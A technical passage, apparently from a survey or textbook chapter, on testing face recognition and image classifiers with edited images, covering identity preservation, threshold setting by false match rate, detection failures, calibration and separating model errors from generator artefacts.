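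The obvious solution is to certify the mutants with an independent recogniser. The first row of the table shows that R can make as many mistakes as S without distorting the result, as long as their mistakes are unrelated. That condition is hard to check. Many recognisers were trained on the same photographs. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) compared four face recognition networks, two trained on the dataset WebFace4M and two on MS1MV2. A company that buys a commercial product may never learn which data its developers used.

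Even networks with different training sets, such as ArcFace and AdaFace, arrange faces in similar ways. Their vectors cannot usefully be compared directly. At a threshold that accepted 1% of non-mated pairs from LFW, direct comparison accepted only 0.8% of mated pairs. Rubab and her co-authors then applied one rotation, fitted on photographs of other people, to all the ArcFace vectors, and the share rose to 96.7%. On another collection it rose from 1.2% to 68.4%. McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2021), in *Canonical Face Embeddings*, had already found that ten face verification networks were nearly equivalent after a rotation. A shared arrangement makes shared errors more likely, but it does not prove that two networks fail on the same difficult faces.

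### Limiting the edit instead

A tester can avoid using a recogniser as judge by making only small edits. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, did this with StyleGAN. They moved a face's latent list w along five of InterfaceGAN's directions, for pose, age, gender, smile and glasses:

w′ = w + δ₁n₁ + … + δ₅n₅, where (δ₁/ε₁)² + … + (δ₅/ε₅)² ≤ 1

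Each ε is the largest step allowed in one direction when no other attribute changes. The values were 0.8 for smile, 0.5 for pose, age and glasses, and 0.2 for gender. When several attributes change, the sum limits their combined steps. A step of 0.3 towards glasses uses 0.36 of the limit, and a step of 0.4 in pose uses the remaining 0.64.

Pérez and his colleagues generated 100,000 synthetic people and attacked 5,000 of them. For each face, they used a gradient-based search to look for an edit within the allowance that made a recogniser match the face to someone else. The search succeeded for 15% of the faces with ArcFace, and for 23% and 29% with two versions of FaceNet. As with other searches for harmful edits, these are not error rates for ordinary use. Accuracy under attack also fell as the database grew, from around 85% with 5,000 people to around 70% with a million.

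For all three recognisers, the successful attacks used most of their allowed change on glasses and least on smile and gender. This ranking depends partly on the limits, because the limit for gender is so small that even an attack that uses all of it can barely change the face.

The researchers set the limits by inspecting many generated faces and choosing values at which a face "arguably" still belonged to the same person. They applied the same values to everyone. The results depend on that choice. With all the limits cut to a quarter, ArcFace remained correct on 98.3% of the attacked faces, compared with 84.9% at the chosen limits. With limits eight times as large, it was correct on 4.1%, but many of those faces may have become other people.

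Another search was designed to find the smallest harmful edit. It found a harmful edit for every face, but with ArcFace only three of the 5,000 edits were within the allowance. The gradient-based search had found about 755 such edits with ArcFace, so the other search must have missed many smaller ones. Its results therefore do not help to settle when an edited face stops being the same person.

The method avoids the circularity because it does not use a recogniser to validate the edited faces. Human judges still have to decide whether those faces show the same people.

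### What people see in edited faces

Mecke, Buschek and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Lands Between*, asked 100 people to judge how similar pairs of faces were and whether they showed the same person. The researchers generated 40 faces with StyleGAN2 and made 28 comparison images for each, giving 1,120 pairs, and ten people judged each pair. Some comparison images were small random steps away from the original in latent space, and others lay on the path to a different face. For a third group, the researchers started from a different face and searched for changes that made the open-source recogniser Dlib rate it as similar to the original.

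The table shows how often people answered "same person" and how often three recognisers accepted the pair at their default thresholds.

| Image compared with the original | People | Dlib | FaceNet | OpenFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest random step | 84% | 99% | 81% | 61% |
| Largest random step | 34% | 72% | 50% | 24% |
| A quarter of the way to another face | 59% | 88% | 64% | 33% |
| Halfway to another face | 13% | 35% | 23% | 10% |
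| Another face | 2% | 2% | 2% | 7% |
| Another face, altered most strongly to match in Dlib | 31% | 99% | 70% | 22% |

A tester who used Dlib's default threshold to certify mutants would keep many that most people consider a different person. After the largest random step, Dlib accepted 72% of the faces, while people called only 34% the same person. A stricter threshold would reduce this gap, but it would also discard more of the mutants that people accept but Dlib rates as less similar. The pairs that people rated much more alike than Dlib did differed in age, pose or accessories, which a tester is likely to want to examine. Dlib made the opposite error with children, rating pictures of different children as too similar.

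The last row gives more direct evidence of shared errors than the rotation experiments. FaceNet was not used in the search, yet it accepted 70% of the faces altered to make Dlib accept them. Some of these faces had come to resemble the original, but people accepted only 31% of the altered faces. OpenFace was much less affected. These errors are shared false matches. The circularity argument also requires shared false non-matches, which the table does not measure.

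Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Private is Private?*, studied 12 methods of altering faces to protect privacy and found that human raters and face recognisers disagreed in both directions. The 22 raters saw the same person in between 11% and 100% of pairs, depending on the method. Some methods stopped recognisers from matching faces, although the person was still obvious to nearly every rater. With others, recognisers still matched about 99% of the faces, but raters saw the same person in fewer than two-thirds of the pairs.

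A study with 63 participants is less informative than its size suggests. In *Adaptive Adversarial Augmentation for Controllable Face Synthesis*, Suri, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) generated difficult training images by altering faces to increase the errors of several recognisers. Participants compared each altered face with reference pictures of a person, rated the similarity from 1 to 5, and answered whether the identity was the same or said they were not sure. Those with advanced knowledge of AI typically gave ratings between 2 and 3, and the others rated slightly higher. About 65% of participants chose moderately altered images as the hardest that were still recognisable.

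Suri and colleagues conclude that their method preserves identity, but they do not report what share of answers were "yes", "no" and "not sure". Ratings of 2 to 3 are at or below the middle of the scale and could reflect either a difficult picture of the same person or a picture of someone similar.

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, ArcFace, CosFace and FaceNet agreed poorly with people about which edited face was more similar to the original. This disagreement is not necessarily a defect, because developers train recognisers to ignore many differences between pictures of one person. A tester should ask raters whether two pictures show the same person, rather than how similar they look, since a mutant can look quite different from the original and still show that person.

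### How well people match unfamiliar faces

Human judgement is a less reliable standard for identifying faces than for recognising digits or dogs, because people often fail to match strangers even in unedited photographs. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), reviewers recognised only 67% of mated pairs as the same person. They wrongly accepted between 8.5% and 21% of non-mated pairs, and did worse on non-mated pairs that the algorithms scored as more similar. The researchers counted "I am not sure" as "different", which lowers the figure for mated pairs, but the reviewers also seemed to lean towards that answer.

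If a tester discards every mutant that a reviewer calls a different person, the method is circular again, with a human in place of R. At the rate in that study, the tester would discard a third of the mutants with preserved identity, probably including many that are also hard for a recogniser.

Real photographs can serve as a control. The retina researchers compared their readers' answers on edited images with the same readers' performance on real pairs, and for two of the three editing methods the results were similar. A tester can mix unedited mated and non-mated pairs into the questionnaire for faces. Suppose reviewers answer "same" for a share t of the mated pairs, f of the non-mated pairs and a of the edited pairs. If they treat edited faces like real ones, the share p of mutants that preserved identity satisfies

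a = t·p + f·(1 − p), so p = (a − f) / (t − f)

With t = 0.67, f = 0.15 and a = 0.60, p is about 0.87, well above the raw 60%. This is probably an overestimate, because a seed and its mutant usually have the same pose, lighting and clothes, which encourages people to answer "same" even when the face has changed. Huang and colleagues masked the background for a related reason. The formula estimates only the overall share, so it cannot be used to identify which mutants failed.

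*Cross-Person Identity Change Under Source-Coupled Multi-Human Generation* (2026) used both a separate similarity network and a panel of people to judge identity. The panel did not know which method had produced each image, and its results agreed in direction with the network's. This agreement is more convincing than either result alone, but a pair of images that is hard for both the network and the panel will still be hard to classify.

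Ren and colleagues recruited ten people and let only them, or people who knew them personally, compare the generated pictures. Someone who has seen a person tired, laughing and in bad light can notice a wrong chin that a stranger would accept. A company could use the same method with photographs of a few dozen consenting employees, but they would not represent the range of faces at a passport gate.

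## Similarity and confidence scores as pass-or-fail rules

Even when a mutant clearly shows the same person as its seed, the tester still has to turn the system's score into a pass or a fail. Zhu and colleagues used a very simple rule for their four face recognition products:

FaceSimile(x, T(x)) ≥ 80

Here x is the seed, T(x) is the mutant, and FaceSimile is the product's similarity score on a scale from 0 to 100. A mutant that scores 81 passes, and one that scores 79 is a violation. The same threshold applied to all four products, although their average scores on the mutants ranged from about 80 to 99.7.

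### Why 80 means different things

A score of 80 does not mean there is an 80% chance that two pictures show the same person. Face++, which makes one of the four products, advises customers to treat the score as specific to the model. It warns that a 75 from one model may not carry the same risk as a 75 from another, and that thresholds for its on-device software do not automatically apply to its other products. The chance that two pictures show the same person also depends on where the pair comes from. Nearly every traveller at a passport gate is the person in the passport, but nearly every comparison in a search of a large gallery involves two different people.

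The scale is also arbitrary. Suppose a vendor replaces every score s with 10√s, so that 64 becomes 80 and 100 stays 100. The pairs keep the same order, so the recogniser is no better or worse, but a mutant that failed the rule with a score of 64 now passes.

Vendors use different scales and default thresholds. An older page for Microsoft's *Face API* gives a default threshold of 0.5. AWS's *Comparing faces in images* gives a default of 80, though its sample programs use 70 in some programming languages and 80 in others. ADVANCE.AI's *Face Comparison Threshold* lists a general default of 70, but 55 for Nigeria and 64 for Bangladesh. AIGEN's *Face Compare* returns a set of thresholds with each score and advises customers not to store the thresholds, because they can change.

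Even for a single vendor, the same score may not always mean the same thing. According to Tencent Cloud's *DetectFaceSimilarity*, last updated in June 2026, the false match rate is one in 1,000 at a threshold of 70 and one in 10,000 at a threshold of 80. Another Tencent Cloud page for the same service lists the rate at a threshold of 70 as one in 10,000.

In an example with invented figures, two systems, A and B, compare the same 10,000 non-mated and 1,000 mated pairs of unedited photographs.

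| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Non-mated pairs scoring 80 or more | 300 (FMR 3%) | 0 (FMR 0%) |
| Mated pairs scoring below 80 | 2 (FNMR 0.2%) | 150 (FNMR 15%) |
| Threshold at which FMR is 0.1% | 91 | 62 |
| Score of a mutant with added glasses | 85 | 70 |

The mutant scores 85 on system A and 70 on system B, so with a threshold of 80 it passes on A and fails on B. The results reverse if each system's threshold is set to keep its false match rate (FMR) at 0.1%, because the threshold is then 91 for A and 62 for B. A threshold of 80 is lax for A, which scores many pairs of strangers above 80, and strict for B.

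### Setting the threshold on unedited pairs

The remedy is to choose an error rate instead of a score:

1. Pair up unedited photographs of different people and have the system score every pair.
2. Choose an FMR, such as 0.1%, and find the threshold T that this share of the scores reaches.
3. Freeze T.
4. Apply T to mated pairs before and after the edit, using people who were not in step 1, and compare the two FNMRs.

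In *Morphing Attack Potential*, Ferrara, Maltoni and colleagues (2022) used 19,944 non-mated comparisons to carry out the first two steps for four open-source networks. At an FMR of 0.1%, the thresholds were 0.041 for Dlib, 0.174 for VGG-Face, 0.264 for FaceNet and 0.493 for ArcFace. A shared threshold of 0.2 would have been too lax for two networks and too strict for the other two.

A tester can do this with one photograph each of 200 people, which gives 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 non-mated pairs. About 20 of them should reach the threshold at an FMR of 0.1%. But these pairs are too few to check an FMR of one in 100,000, since the expected number of false matches is only 0.2. By a common rule of thumb, a system that accepts none of N independent pairs could still have a true FMR as high as 3/N, or about one in 6,600 here. The real uncertainty is greater because each photograph appears in 199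 pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

In *SCOUT*, Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026) used a fixed threshold to test whether changing attributes such as baldness or glasses interferes with face recognition. They set each network's threshold at a false match rate of 1% on unedited non-mated pairs (images of different people). They then edited only one image in each mated pair (images of the same person) from Labeled Faces in the Wild. Before the edits, the four networks had false non-match rates (FNMRs) between 0.20% and 0.33%. The most harmful of the thousands of edits they tried raised one network's FNMR from 0.23% to 0.73%, and the other networks' rates rose less.

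These small increases are weak evidence about edited photographs. SCOUT changes the vector that the network has computed from a face, so it avoids the artefacts of a redrawn image and the risk that the system fails to find the face. The photographs are also easy for current systems, and an FMR of 1% is far higher than would be acceptable at a border gate.

Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, used the same approach with a much stricter threshold. They drew face masks on photographs from US border crossings and compared them with unmasked portraits from the same people's immigration applications. For each of 89 algorithms, they set the threshold to give an FMR of one in 100,000 on unmasked images. Two algorithms, from Dahua and Deepglint, had almost the same FNMR without masks, 0.38% and 0.39%. With a wide blue mask that covered the nose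 to a typical height, Dahua's rose to 17.8% and Deepglint's to 2.4%.

A tester could instead set a new threshold on edited non-mated pairs, which would measure how well the system can still tell masked people apart. But a gate normally has one threshold for everyone, so keeping the original threshold shows what would happen at the gate.

Some services do not let the tester choose the threshold. Alibaba Cloud describes one, ZOLOZ, that returns a decision along with the score and has a default threshold set for one false match in 100,000. Testing with the vendor's decision is reasonable for someone who will use the product that way. However, if two products run at different false match rates, their false non-match rates on mutants do not show which is more robust to the edit.

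### Changed decisions, score drops and shifted distributions

With a threshold, a change in score counts only if the score crosses the threshold. A tester can also set a limit on how far each pair's score may fall, or look at the scores of all pairs together. In the following invented example, the system compares a reference photograph of each person first with the seed and then with the mutant, using a threshold of 70.

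| Person | Score with seed | Score with mutant | Decision | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95 | 82 | accepted both times | 13 |
| Ben | 73 | 68 | accepted, then rejected | 5 |
| Carla | 64 | 61 | rejected both times | 3 |
| David | 67 | 72 | rejected, then accepted | −5 |

**A changed decision.** If the tester looks for people whom the system accepts before the edit and rejects afterwards, only Ben's pair is a violation. This rule is closest to what users experience, since Ben can no longer get through the gate. Carla's rejection is also an error, but the edit did not cause it. Two decisions changed, but the FNMR is two out of four both before and after the edit, so the tester should record the individual decisions as well as the rate.

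**A drop beyond a tolerance.** With a tolerance of 10 points, only Ana's pair violates the rule. The drop doesn't affect her at the current threshold, but the system would reject her if the operator raised the threshold to 85. The rule can therefore give early warning, for instance when a vendor releases a new version. A lower score may be appropriate, though, because a mask hides part of the face and leaves the system less information to compare.

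Like the 80 rule, the tolerance depends on the product's scale. One way to set it is to measure how much scores vary between unedited photographs of the same person. If a change of 12 points is common between two ordinary photographs, a drop of 10 points after an edit is unremarkable.

SCOUT's edits show that a similarity score can fall a long way with little effect on decisions. For their FNMR test, Todorov and colleagues added a vector of length 1 to the face's own vector, which also has length 1, and rescaled the result. If the two vectors are at right angles, the cosine similarity between the original and the edited face falls from 1 to 1/√2, or about 0.71. Yet no edit raised any network's FNMR by more than half a percentage point. Todorov and colleagues report similarity separately, to describe how far the edit moved the face.

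Pass-or-fail rules can miss a shift in the whole distribution of scores. If an edit lowers all 200 scores in a test by 3 points, there may be no pair that crosses the threshold or exceeds the tolerance, but the consistent fall shows that the edit affects the system. Comparing the whole distributions would reveal the shift and let the tester calculate the false non-match rate (FNMR) at other thresholds.

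The average alone can mislead, because it falls by 3 points whether all 200 scores fall by 3 or ten fall by 60 and the rest stay the same. In the second case, ten people may no longer be able to use the gate. With enough images, a statistical test will detect even a shift of a tenth of a point, so a statistically significant difference is not by itself a failure.

### Choosing the comparison image

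The 80 rule compares each mutant with its own seed. *Morphy*, the later testing tool from the same group, does the same. It starts with the original image on both sides of the comparison, then replaces one side with the mutant. The two pictures therefore have the same pose, expression, lighting and camera, and usually the same background. The background may matter little because many recognisers crop closely around the face, but the other similarities remain.

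A passport gate has a harder task because it compares the face in front of the camera with a photograph taken on another day, often years earlier. Their similarity score may already be close to the threshold before the traveller puts on glasses, so a small additional change can cause a rejection.

The geometry of the vectors makes this clearer. Let r be the vector for another photograph of the person, x the vector for the seed and x′ the vector for the mutant. Suppose, with invented figures, that the threshold is 0.40 and that

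cos(x, x′) = 0.85 and cos(r, x) = 0.45

The mutant easily matches its seed. If the edit has moved the vector in a direction unrelated to r (at right angles to both r and x), then

cos(r, x′) = 0.85 × 0.45 ≈ 0.38

and the system rejects the mutant when it compares it with the other photograph. Other directions would give other results. The two known scores allow cos(r, x′) to be anywhere between −0.09 and 0.85, so a high score against the seed does not guarantee a match with a different picture.

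A tester who uses a second photograph of the same person also has to score the unedited seed against it, because some mated pairs fail without any edit. Otherwise, the tester might blame the glasses for rejections that would have happened anyway. When Ferrara and colleagues compared genuine photographs with ten pictures of the same person at a simulated gate, ArcFace rejected 6.0% of the pairs and the other three networks rejected between 27.5% and 31.4%.

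To use a second photograph, someone must know that it shows the same person. A tester with only one picture per person can still compare each mutant with its seed. This comparison is very favourable to the system, so an acceptance is only weak evidence that the system would cope at a gate. A rejection is strong evidence of a weakness, provided the edit has preserved identity.

One reference photograph may be unusually bad. AWS recommends comparing a face with several source images to reduce false negatives, and a tester can do the same to see whether a rejection depends on a particular picture. But if the product itself uses only one reference, the tester should report the results of single comparisons, not the best of several. By default, AWS's service returns only matches that score at least 80, so a tester who wants to measure how far scores drop has to lower that threshold first.

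### Testing pairs of different people

Tests on mated pairs cannot detect false matches. An edit can cause false matches by making two people look more alike, for example by putting the same heavy glasses frames on both or removing the hair that distinguished them. Such an edit may raise the scores of both mated and non-mated pairs. The FNMR then falls, which looks like an improvement, but the system is also more likely to accept one person as another.

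The tester therefore has to apply the frozen threshold to edited non-mated pairs as well. With 19,900 pairs and an FMR of 0.1%, about 20 should match before the edit. If 60 match after the tester adds the same glasses to both faces, the FMR has tripled. Editing one face in some tests and both in others is useful, because comparing two travellers in similar sunglasses is a different problem from comparing one traveller in sunglasses with a bare-faced passport photograph.

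Ngan and colleagues report both error rates for this reason. In most cases, the masks lowered the FMR, usually by less than a factor of two, so they did not make it easier for impostors to get through. The study compared masked faces with unmasked ones. It did not test pairs in which both faces were masked, where the masks' shared shape and colour might have raised the FMR.

Making non-mated pairs also requires care. Zhu and colleagues' *Morphy* includes an experiment with pairs of different people, but the published code picks two images at random for each pair without checking that they are different. With 200 images, about one pair in 200 would consist of a picture and itself, which the system would rightly accept. If these pairs were counted as false matches, they alone would give an FMR of 0.5%, five times a target of 0.1%.

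### When the system finds no face

Sometimes a system returns no score because it cannot find a face in the mutant. Zhu and colleagues left these cases out of their results, along with cases where the connection to an online service timed out. In their data for Tencent's product, one of the 200 faces has a perfect average because only a few of its 13 mutants have scores, and all of those scores are 100.

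*Morphy* does the reverse for at least one online service. If anything goes wrong during a comparison, its code returns a similarity of zero, so a network failure counts as a false non-match on a mated pair and as a correct rejection on a non-mated pair.

It is better to treat the causes of an error separately. Tencent Cloud has separate error codes for a missing face, poor image quality and a timeout. A timeout provides no information about the edit, so it makes sense to try again. If the system found a face in the seed but finds none in a valid mutant, the edit has caused a failure, unless the system should refuse the mutant, for example because the face is wearing dark sunglasses.

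Ferrara and colleagues give the formulas from the international standard for biometric testing that combine both kinds of failure. If a is the share of images from which the system can't obtain a usable face, then

false rejection rate = a + FNMR · (1 − a)

false acceptance rate = FMR · (1 − a)

Suppose a system finds no face in 20 of 200 mutants and rejects 9 of the remaining 180. Its FNMR on the images it could process is 5%, but its false rejection rate is 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 14.5%, or 29 of 200. Leaving out the undetected faces would hide 20 of the 29 failures. A drawback of the second formula is that a system that never finds a face has a false acceptance rate of zero, because it never accepts an impostor.

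Ngan and colleagues assign a low score to every comparison involving an image that the algorithm failed to process. They therefore count these failures in the FNMR, and they also list them in a separate table. Some algorithms failed to process up to 100% of masked images. A system may also mistake something else for a face and return a low score without an error message. This is a face detection error, but the low score makes it look like a matching error.

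### Why falling confidence is weak evidence of error

Testers of image classifiers can check only whether the predicted class stays the same, or they can also limit how far the confidence score may fall. The size of that limit can largely determine the results, as it did in Yousaf and colleagues' underwater tests.

A good classifier should often output lower confidence for a transformed image. If fog hides half of a car, the image contains less evidence that the object is a car. A rule that penalises every large fall in confidence would favour a classifier that outputs a confidence of 0.99 for every image.

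The size of the fall also depends on an adjustment that never changes the answer. In temperature scaling, engineers divide the classifier's raw number z for each class by a constant T before applying the softmax:

confidence scores = softmax(z / T)

Suppose a classifier with two classes produces raw numbers of 4 and 1 for the seed and 2 and 1 for the mutant. With T = 1, its confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.73, a drop of 0.22. With T = 2, it falls from 0.82 to 0.62, a drop of 0.195 before rounding. Under a tolerance of 0.20, the first drop is a violation and the second is a pass, even though the classifier chooses the same class for every picture at both values of T.

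Engineers use temperature scaling to improve a classifier's calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its chance of being right, so that it is correct on about 80% of the pictures to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, the tester sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

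ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of pictures in bin b and N is the total. The calculation requires labels, and the result depends somewhat on the choice of bins, especially when the test set is small.

A model that is well calibrated on ordinary pictures may be poorly calibrated on edited ones. In an invented example, a model labels 100 clear pictures, all in one bin, with an average confidence of 0.90 and gets 88 right, so the ECE is 0.02. After the tester adds fog, the average confidence is 0.84 and only 60 answers are correct, so the ECE is 0.24. Accuracy has fallen by 28 percentage points but confidence by only 6, so a tester who relied on confidence would have missed most of the drop in accuracy.

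Real classifiers can do much worse. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports ECEs above 55% when classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs were tested on sketches of the same kinds of object. A new training method often reduced this to less than 15%, which is still a large gap between confidence and accuracy for anyone using confidence in place of labels.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, from wildlife photographs to mammograms, and tested them on real changes such as a different scanner or location. Classifiers that started from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. Adjusting the scores using a few unrelated pictures also improved calibration on changed images. But methods that improved calibration on changed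 images often made it worse on ordinary ones, so a difference in confidence before and after an edit may reflect that trade-off.

Results on artificially altered images may not hold for real changes. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), for example, AugMix, a method that trains on heavily altered images, performed well on artificial corruptions but poorly on a collection of real changes.

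A more accurate classifier does not necessarily have more useful confidence scores. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) ranked models for satellite images twice, once by accuracy and once by how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On clean images the two rankings mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Under artificial cloud and sensor noise the correlation fell as low as −0.53, at which point the more accurate models tended to have less informative confidence scores. Recalibrating the models after training still left large errors under cloud.

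Confidence is therefore a poor oracle, although it can help a tester decide which mutants to inspect by hand first. A fall in confidence matters when the product acts on it. If a photo app asks the user to confirm any label with a confidence below 0.6, a cat label whose confidence falls from 0.91 to 0.52 triggers a new confirmation request, which the tester can treat as a changed decision.

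## Telling a model weakness from an editing artefact

Suppose a tester has set the threshold on pairs of unedited photographs, and a recogniser rejects Ana's photograph after editing software has added glasses. The recogniser may be at fault, but the software may also have changed the image in a way that real glasses would not. There are five main possibilities.

| Cause | What may have happened to Ana | Evidence for it |
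|---|---|---|
| The system mishandles the intended attribute | the recogniser can't cope with glasses | real photographs with and without glasses give a similar drop |
| The edit changed other attributes | the editor also thickened her eyebrows | people who label both images find a second difference |
| The generator lost detail | redrawing the face smoothed away a scar | the score also falls when the generator redraws the face without an edit |
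| Face detection or alignment failed | the recogniser took the frame for an eyebrow and cropped the face badly | the score recovers when the tester corrects the crop |
| The mutant lost its label | the edited face is no longer Ana's | people say the two images show different people |

Several of these can happen at once. Alignment is the easiest to check if the edit has kept the head in place, because the tester can crop both images using the eye positions from the seed. If the score recovers, the original crop was the problem. A bad crop is still a true failure of the product if real glasses would also cause it, but not if it was caused by a smudge that the generator left beside an eye.

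### Rebuilding the image without an edit

A generator such as AttGAN redraws the whole picture, so the tester can also run it with the attribute list unchanged. Any difference between the seed image and this reconstruction comes from the generator, not the glasses.

In an invented example, a recogniser has a threshold of 80. Ana's seed scores 100 against itself, 93 against its unedited reconstruction and 78 against the image with glasses, which is a violation. The drop of 22 points splits into two parts:

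drop from the reconstruction = 100 − 93 = 7

drop from the edit = 93 − 78 = 15

The edit alone would leave a score of 100 − 15 = 85, and the reconstruction alone leaves 93, so each passes on its own. The score falls below 80 only when the two are combined, so the tester should not count this violation as a true failure. The glasses still lower the score by 15 points, which might matter at a stricter threshold.

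This calculation depends on the two effects being additive. Rebuilding must cause the same 7-point drop with or without the glasses, and the glasses must cause the same 15-point drop whether or not the generator redraws the face. The effects may not be additive. If rebuilding mainly blurs the eyes, dark lenses would hide the damage, and the edit would account for more than 15 of the 22 points. Or the recogniser might work on smooth skin and on glasses separately, but not on both together.

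The tester can partly check this by comparing the reconstruction with the edited image. If the score is 100 times the cosine similarity, this third score could be anywhere from 50 to 96, given the two known scores. A high score would support the pass, but the comparison is lenient because two images from one generator may share artefacts that make them look more alike. When Todorov and colleagues compared SCOUT with two image editors, they measured how well the editors preserved identity relative to a rebuilt face instead of the original photograph. They note that this favours the editors, since the loss from rebuilding does not count against them.

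Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, give the no-edit control a formal basis. They write f(x, a, a*) for a function that takes an image x with attributes a and returns the image it would have been with attributes a*. If nothing changes, the function should return the original:

f(x, a, a) = x

They call this property composition and measure how far a generator departs from it by applying the null edit repeatedly and computing the distance from x. Repetition makes a faint corruption easier to see and shows what kind of detail the generator tends to lose. They propose two more checks. Effectiveness is whether the edited image has the requested attribute. Reversibility is whether adding the glasses and then removing them restores the original. Even a perfect editor may fail the reversibility check if the glasses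 hid something.

The effect of rebuilding an image depends on the generator and the system under test. In *PRISM* (2025), which edits medical images with a diffusion model, a classifier's raw outputs barely changed on rebuilt images, although the diffusion model garbled small text. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) found a larger effect. The researchers had an image editor remove an object from each of 500 pictures, then process the same original pictures with an instruction to preserve everything. They measured how far the probabilities of a vision-language model's possible answers moved, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model reasoned step by step, the probabilities moved by 0.079 after the no-edit rebuild and by about 0.138 after the removal. The researchers rightly conclude that artefacts alone do not explain the effect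 of removal, but the rebuild still produced a shift more than half as large. With the other prompt format, the shift from the rebuild was about a third as large as the shift from the removal.

This control can give a perfect score even if the generator damages images when it makes a change. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) proves that its editor returns the seed unchanged when the attribute already has the requested value. With such an editor, the reconstruction would score 100, and the calculation would attribute all 22 points to the glasses, including any lost to that damage. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) raises a similar problem for diffusion models that use guidance, a technique that exaggerates the requested change. A null edit has no change to exaggerate, so it reveals little about the images that guidance produces. The researchers rely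 on effectiveness and reversibility instead.

### Other edits as controls

To test the generator while it is changing something, the tester can request an edit of similar size that should not matter, such as a different shirt. If Ana's picture with a new shirt scores 80, only two points more than the one with glasses, most of the drop comes from editing itself. *RA-ClipScore* (2026) uses this kind of control to validate two measures meant to detect shifts in the attributes of a set of faces. Both measures rose as the researchers mixed in faces edited to have makeup or a fringe, but stayed nearly constant when the faces were edited with the same tool and the neutral prompt "person".

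It is hard to judge whether two edits are of similar size. Glasses change few pixels, but those pixels surround the eyes, while a face recogniser may crop out an edited shirt altogether. A plaster on the cheek would be a closer match for the glasses.

If the generator can add an attribute gradually, the tester can plot the score against the strength of the edit. Suppose Ana's image scores 100 before processing, then 93, 89, 85, 82 and 78 as the strength rises from zero to full in equal steps. The seven points lost at zero strength come from rebuilding the image, and the steady fall after that follows the edit. If the score instead dropped to 79 at the weakest edit and then barely changed, that would suggest the recogniser is reacting to the editing process. *ImageNet-E* (2023) grades its edits for object classifiers, for example by shrinking the object to a tenth and then a twentieth of the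 picture, and reports the loss of accuracy at each setting.

Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) observed a similar early drop in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, which evaluated about a million images. They gave six popular editors celebrity photographs and a series of four instructions for each, such as a new hair colour followed by a hat. A recogniser compared every result with other photographs of the same celebrity. Similarity fell with each edit but fell most at the first, which the researchers attribute to the step from a real photograph to a generated one.

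That is plausible, but their selection of photographs would produce some of the same pattern. They kept only CelebA photographs whose best match among the celebrity's other pictures had a similarity above 0.95. Scores selected for being exceptionally high are likely to fall after almost any change.

If the drop in the model's performance is due to one generator's artefacts, an unrelated generator should not reproduce it. *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (2026) shows how much the choice of generator can matter. It used ChatGPT and Gemini to remove masks from the faces of US senators and compared the results with reference photographs. The squared correlation between the two generators' scores was only 0.18, so a senator's score with one was a poor guide to the score with the other. A single generator also returns a different face each time, so it is worth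 making several mutants per seed.

At a threshold that accepts one in a million pairs of images of different people, the recogniser rejected 45% to 52% of the unmasked faces but hardly any ordinary pairs of images of the same person. The generators had to invent the nose and mouth that the masks had covered, so it would be a mistake to call this a weakness of the recogniser.

Agreement between generators is easier to find for broad trends than for single images. Todorov and colleagues turned edited face vectors back into pictures with two independently trained decoders. The pictures from both decoders showed the intended change for all four attributes tested, but to different degrees. *Is This Edit Correct?* (2026), a benchmark for image editors, rebuilt its source images with a second generator and found that the ranking of the editors stayed largely the same. Either result could hold even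 if many individual images were misleading.

### Attributes that change together

Neither varying the strength of an edit nor rebuilding the image without one can detect a second attribute that changes along with the intended one. If an editor always thickens the eyebrows when it adds glasses, both changes grow with the strength of the edit and both are absent from the rebuilt image. The eyebrows are then a confounder, because they vary with the attribute being tested and may themselves cause the result.

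Such entanglement remains common in recent editors. *AttDiff-GAN* (2026) reports that two older face editors changed a person's apparent gender when asked to remove a smile. In *Causal-Adapter* (2025), an instruction to make a man look old also added glasses under one description of the original photograph but not under another. *PRIVATEEDIT* (2026) describes editors that reshape a face to suit the prompt, for instance by making it more symmetrical for a "professional" portrait.

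Nair and colleagues used a language model to count unrequested changes to hair, facial hair, hats, glasses and head position, and found about 25 for every 100 instructions. On CelebA, the rate ranged from 14 per 100 with Google's Nano Banana to 64 with Flux-Dev. The language model's labels matched human ones only about 80% of the time, so some of the changes may not be real. Using a second generator would not have exposed all of them, because four of the six editors frequently added a handlebar moustache when asked for long sideburns.

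The editors also made more unrequested changes to images of men and older people. For hair edits on CelebA, Nano Banana made 20 unrequested changes per 100 instructions on older faces and 13 on younger ones. If a recogniser then rejected more of the older faces, the tester might report an age bias that came at least partly from the editor.

The best remedy so far is to have people label the images and then adjust for what they find. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, did this for two classifiers that label faces as male or female. They used StyleGAN2 to draw 1,000 sets of eight faces, covering every combination of light or dark skin, short or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Five people labelled each image for each attribute, including ones that the researchers had not meant to change, such as beards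 and makeup. A regression then estimated the contribution of each attribute to the classifier's error e:

e = β₀ + β₁ · (long hair) + β₂ · (beard) + … + noise

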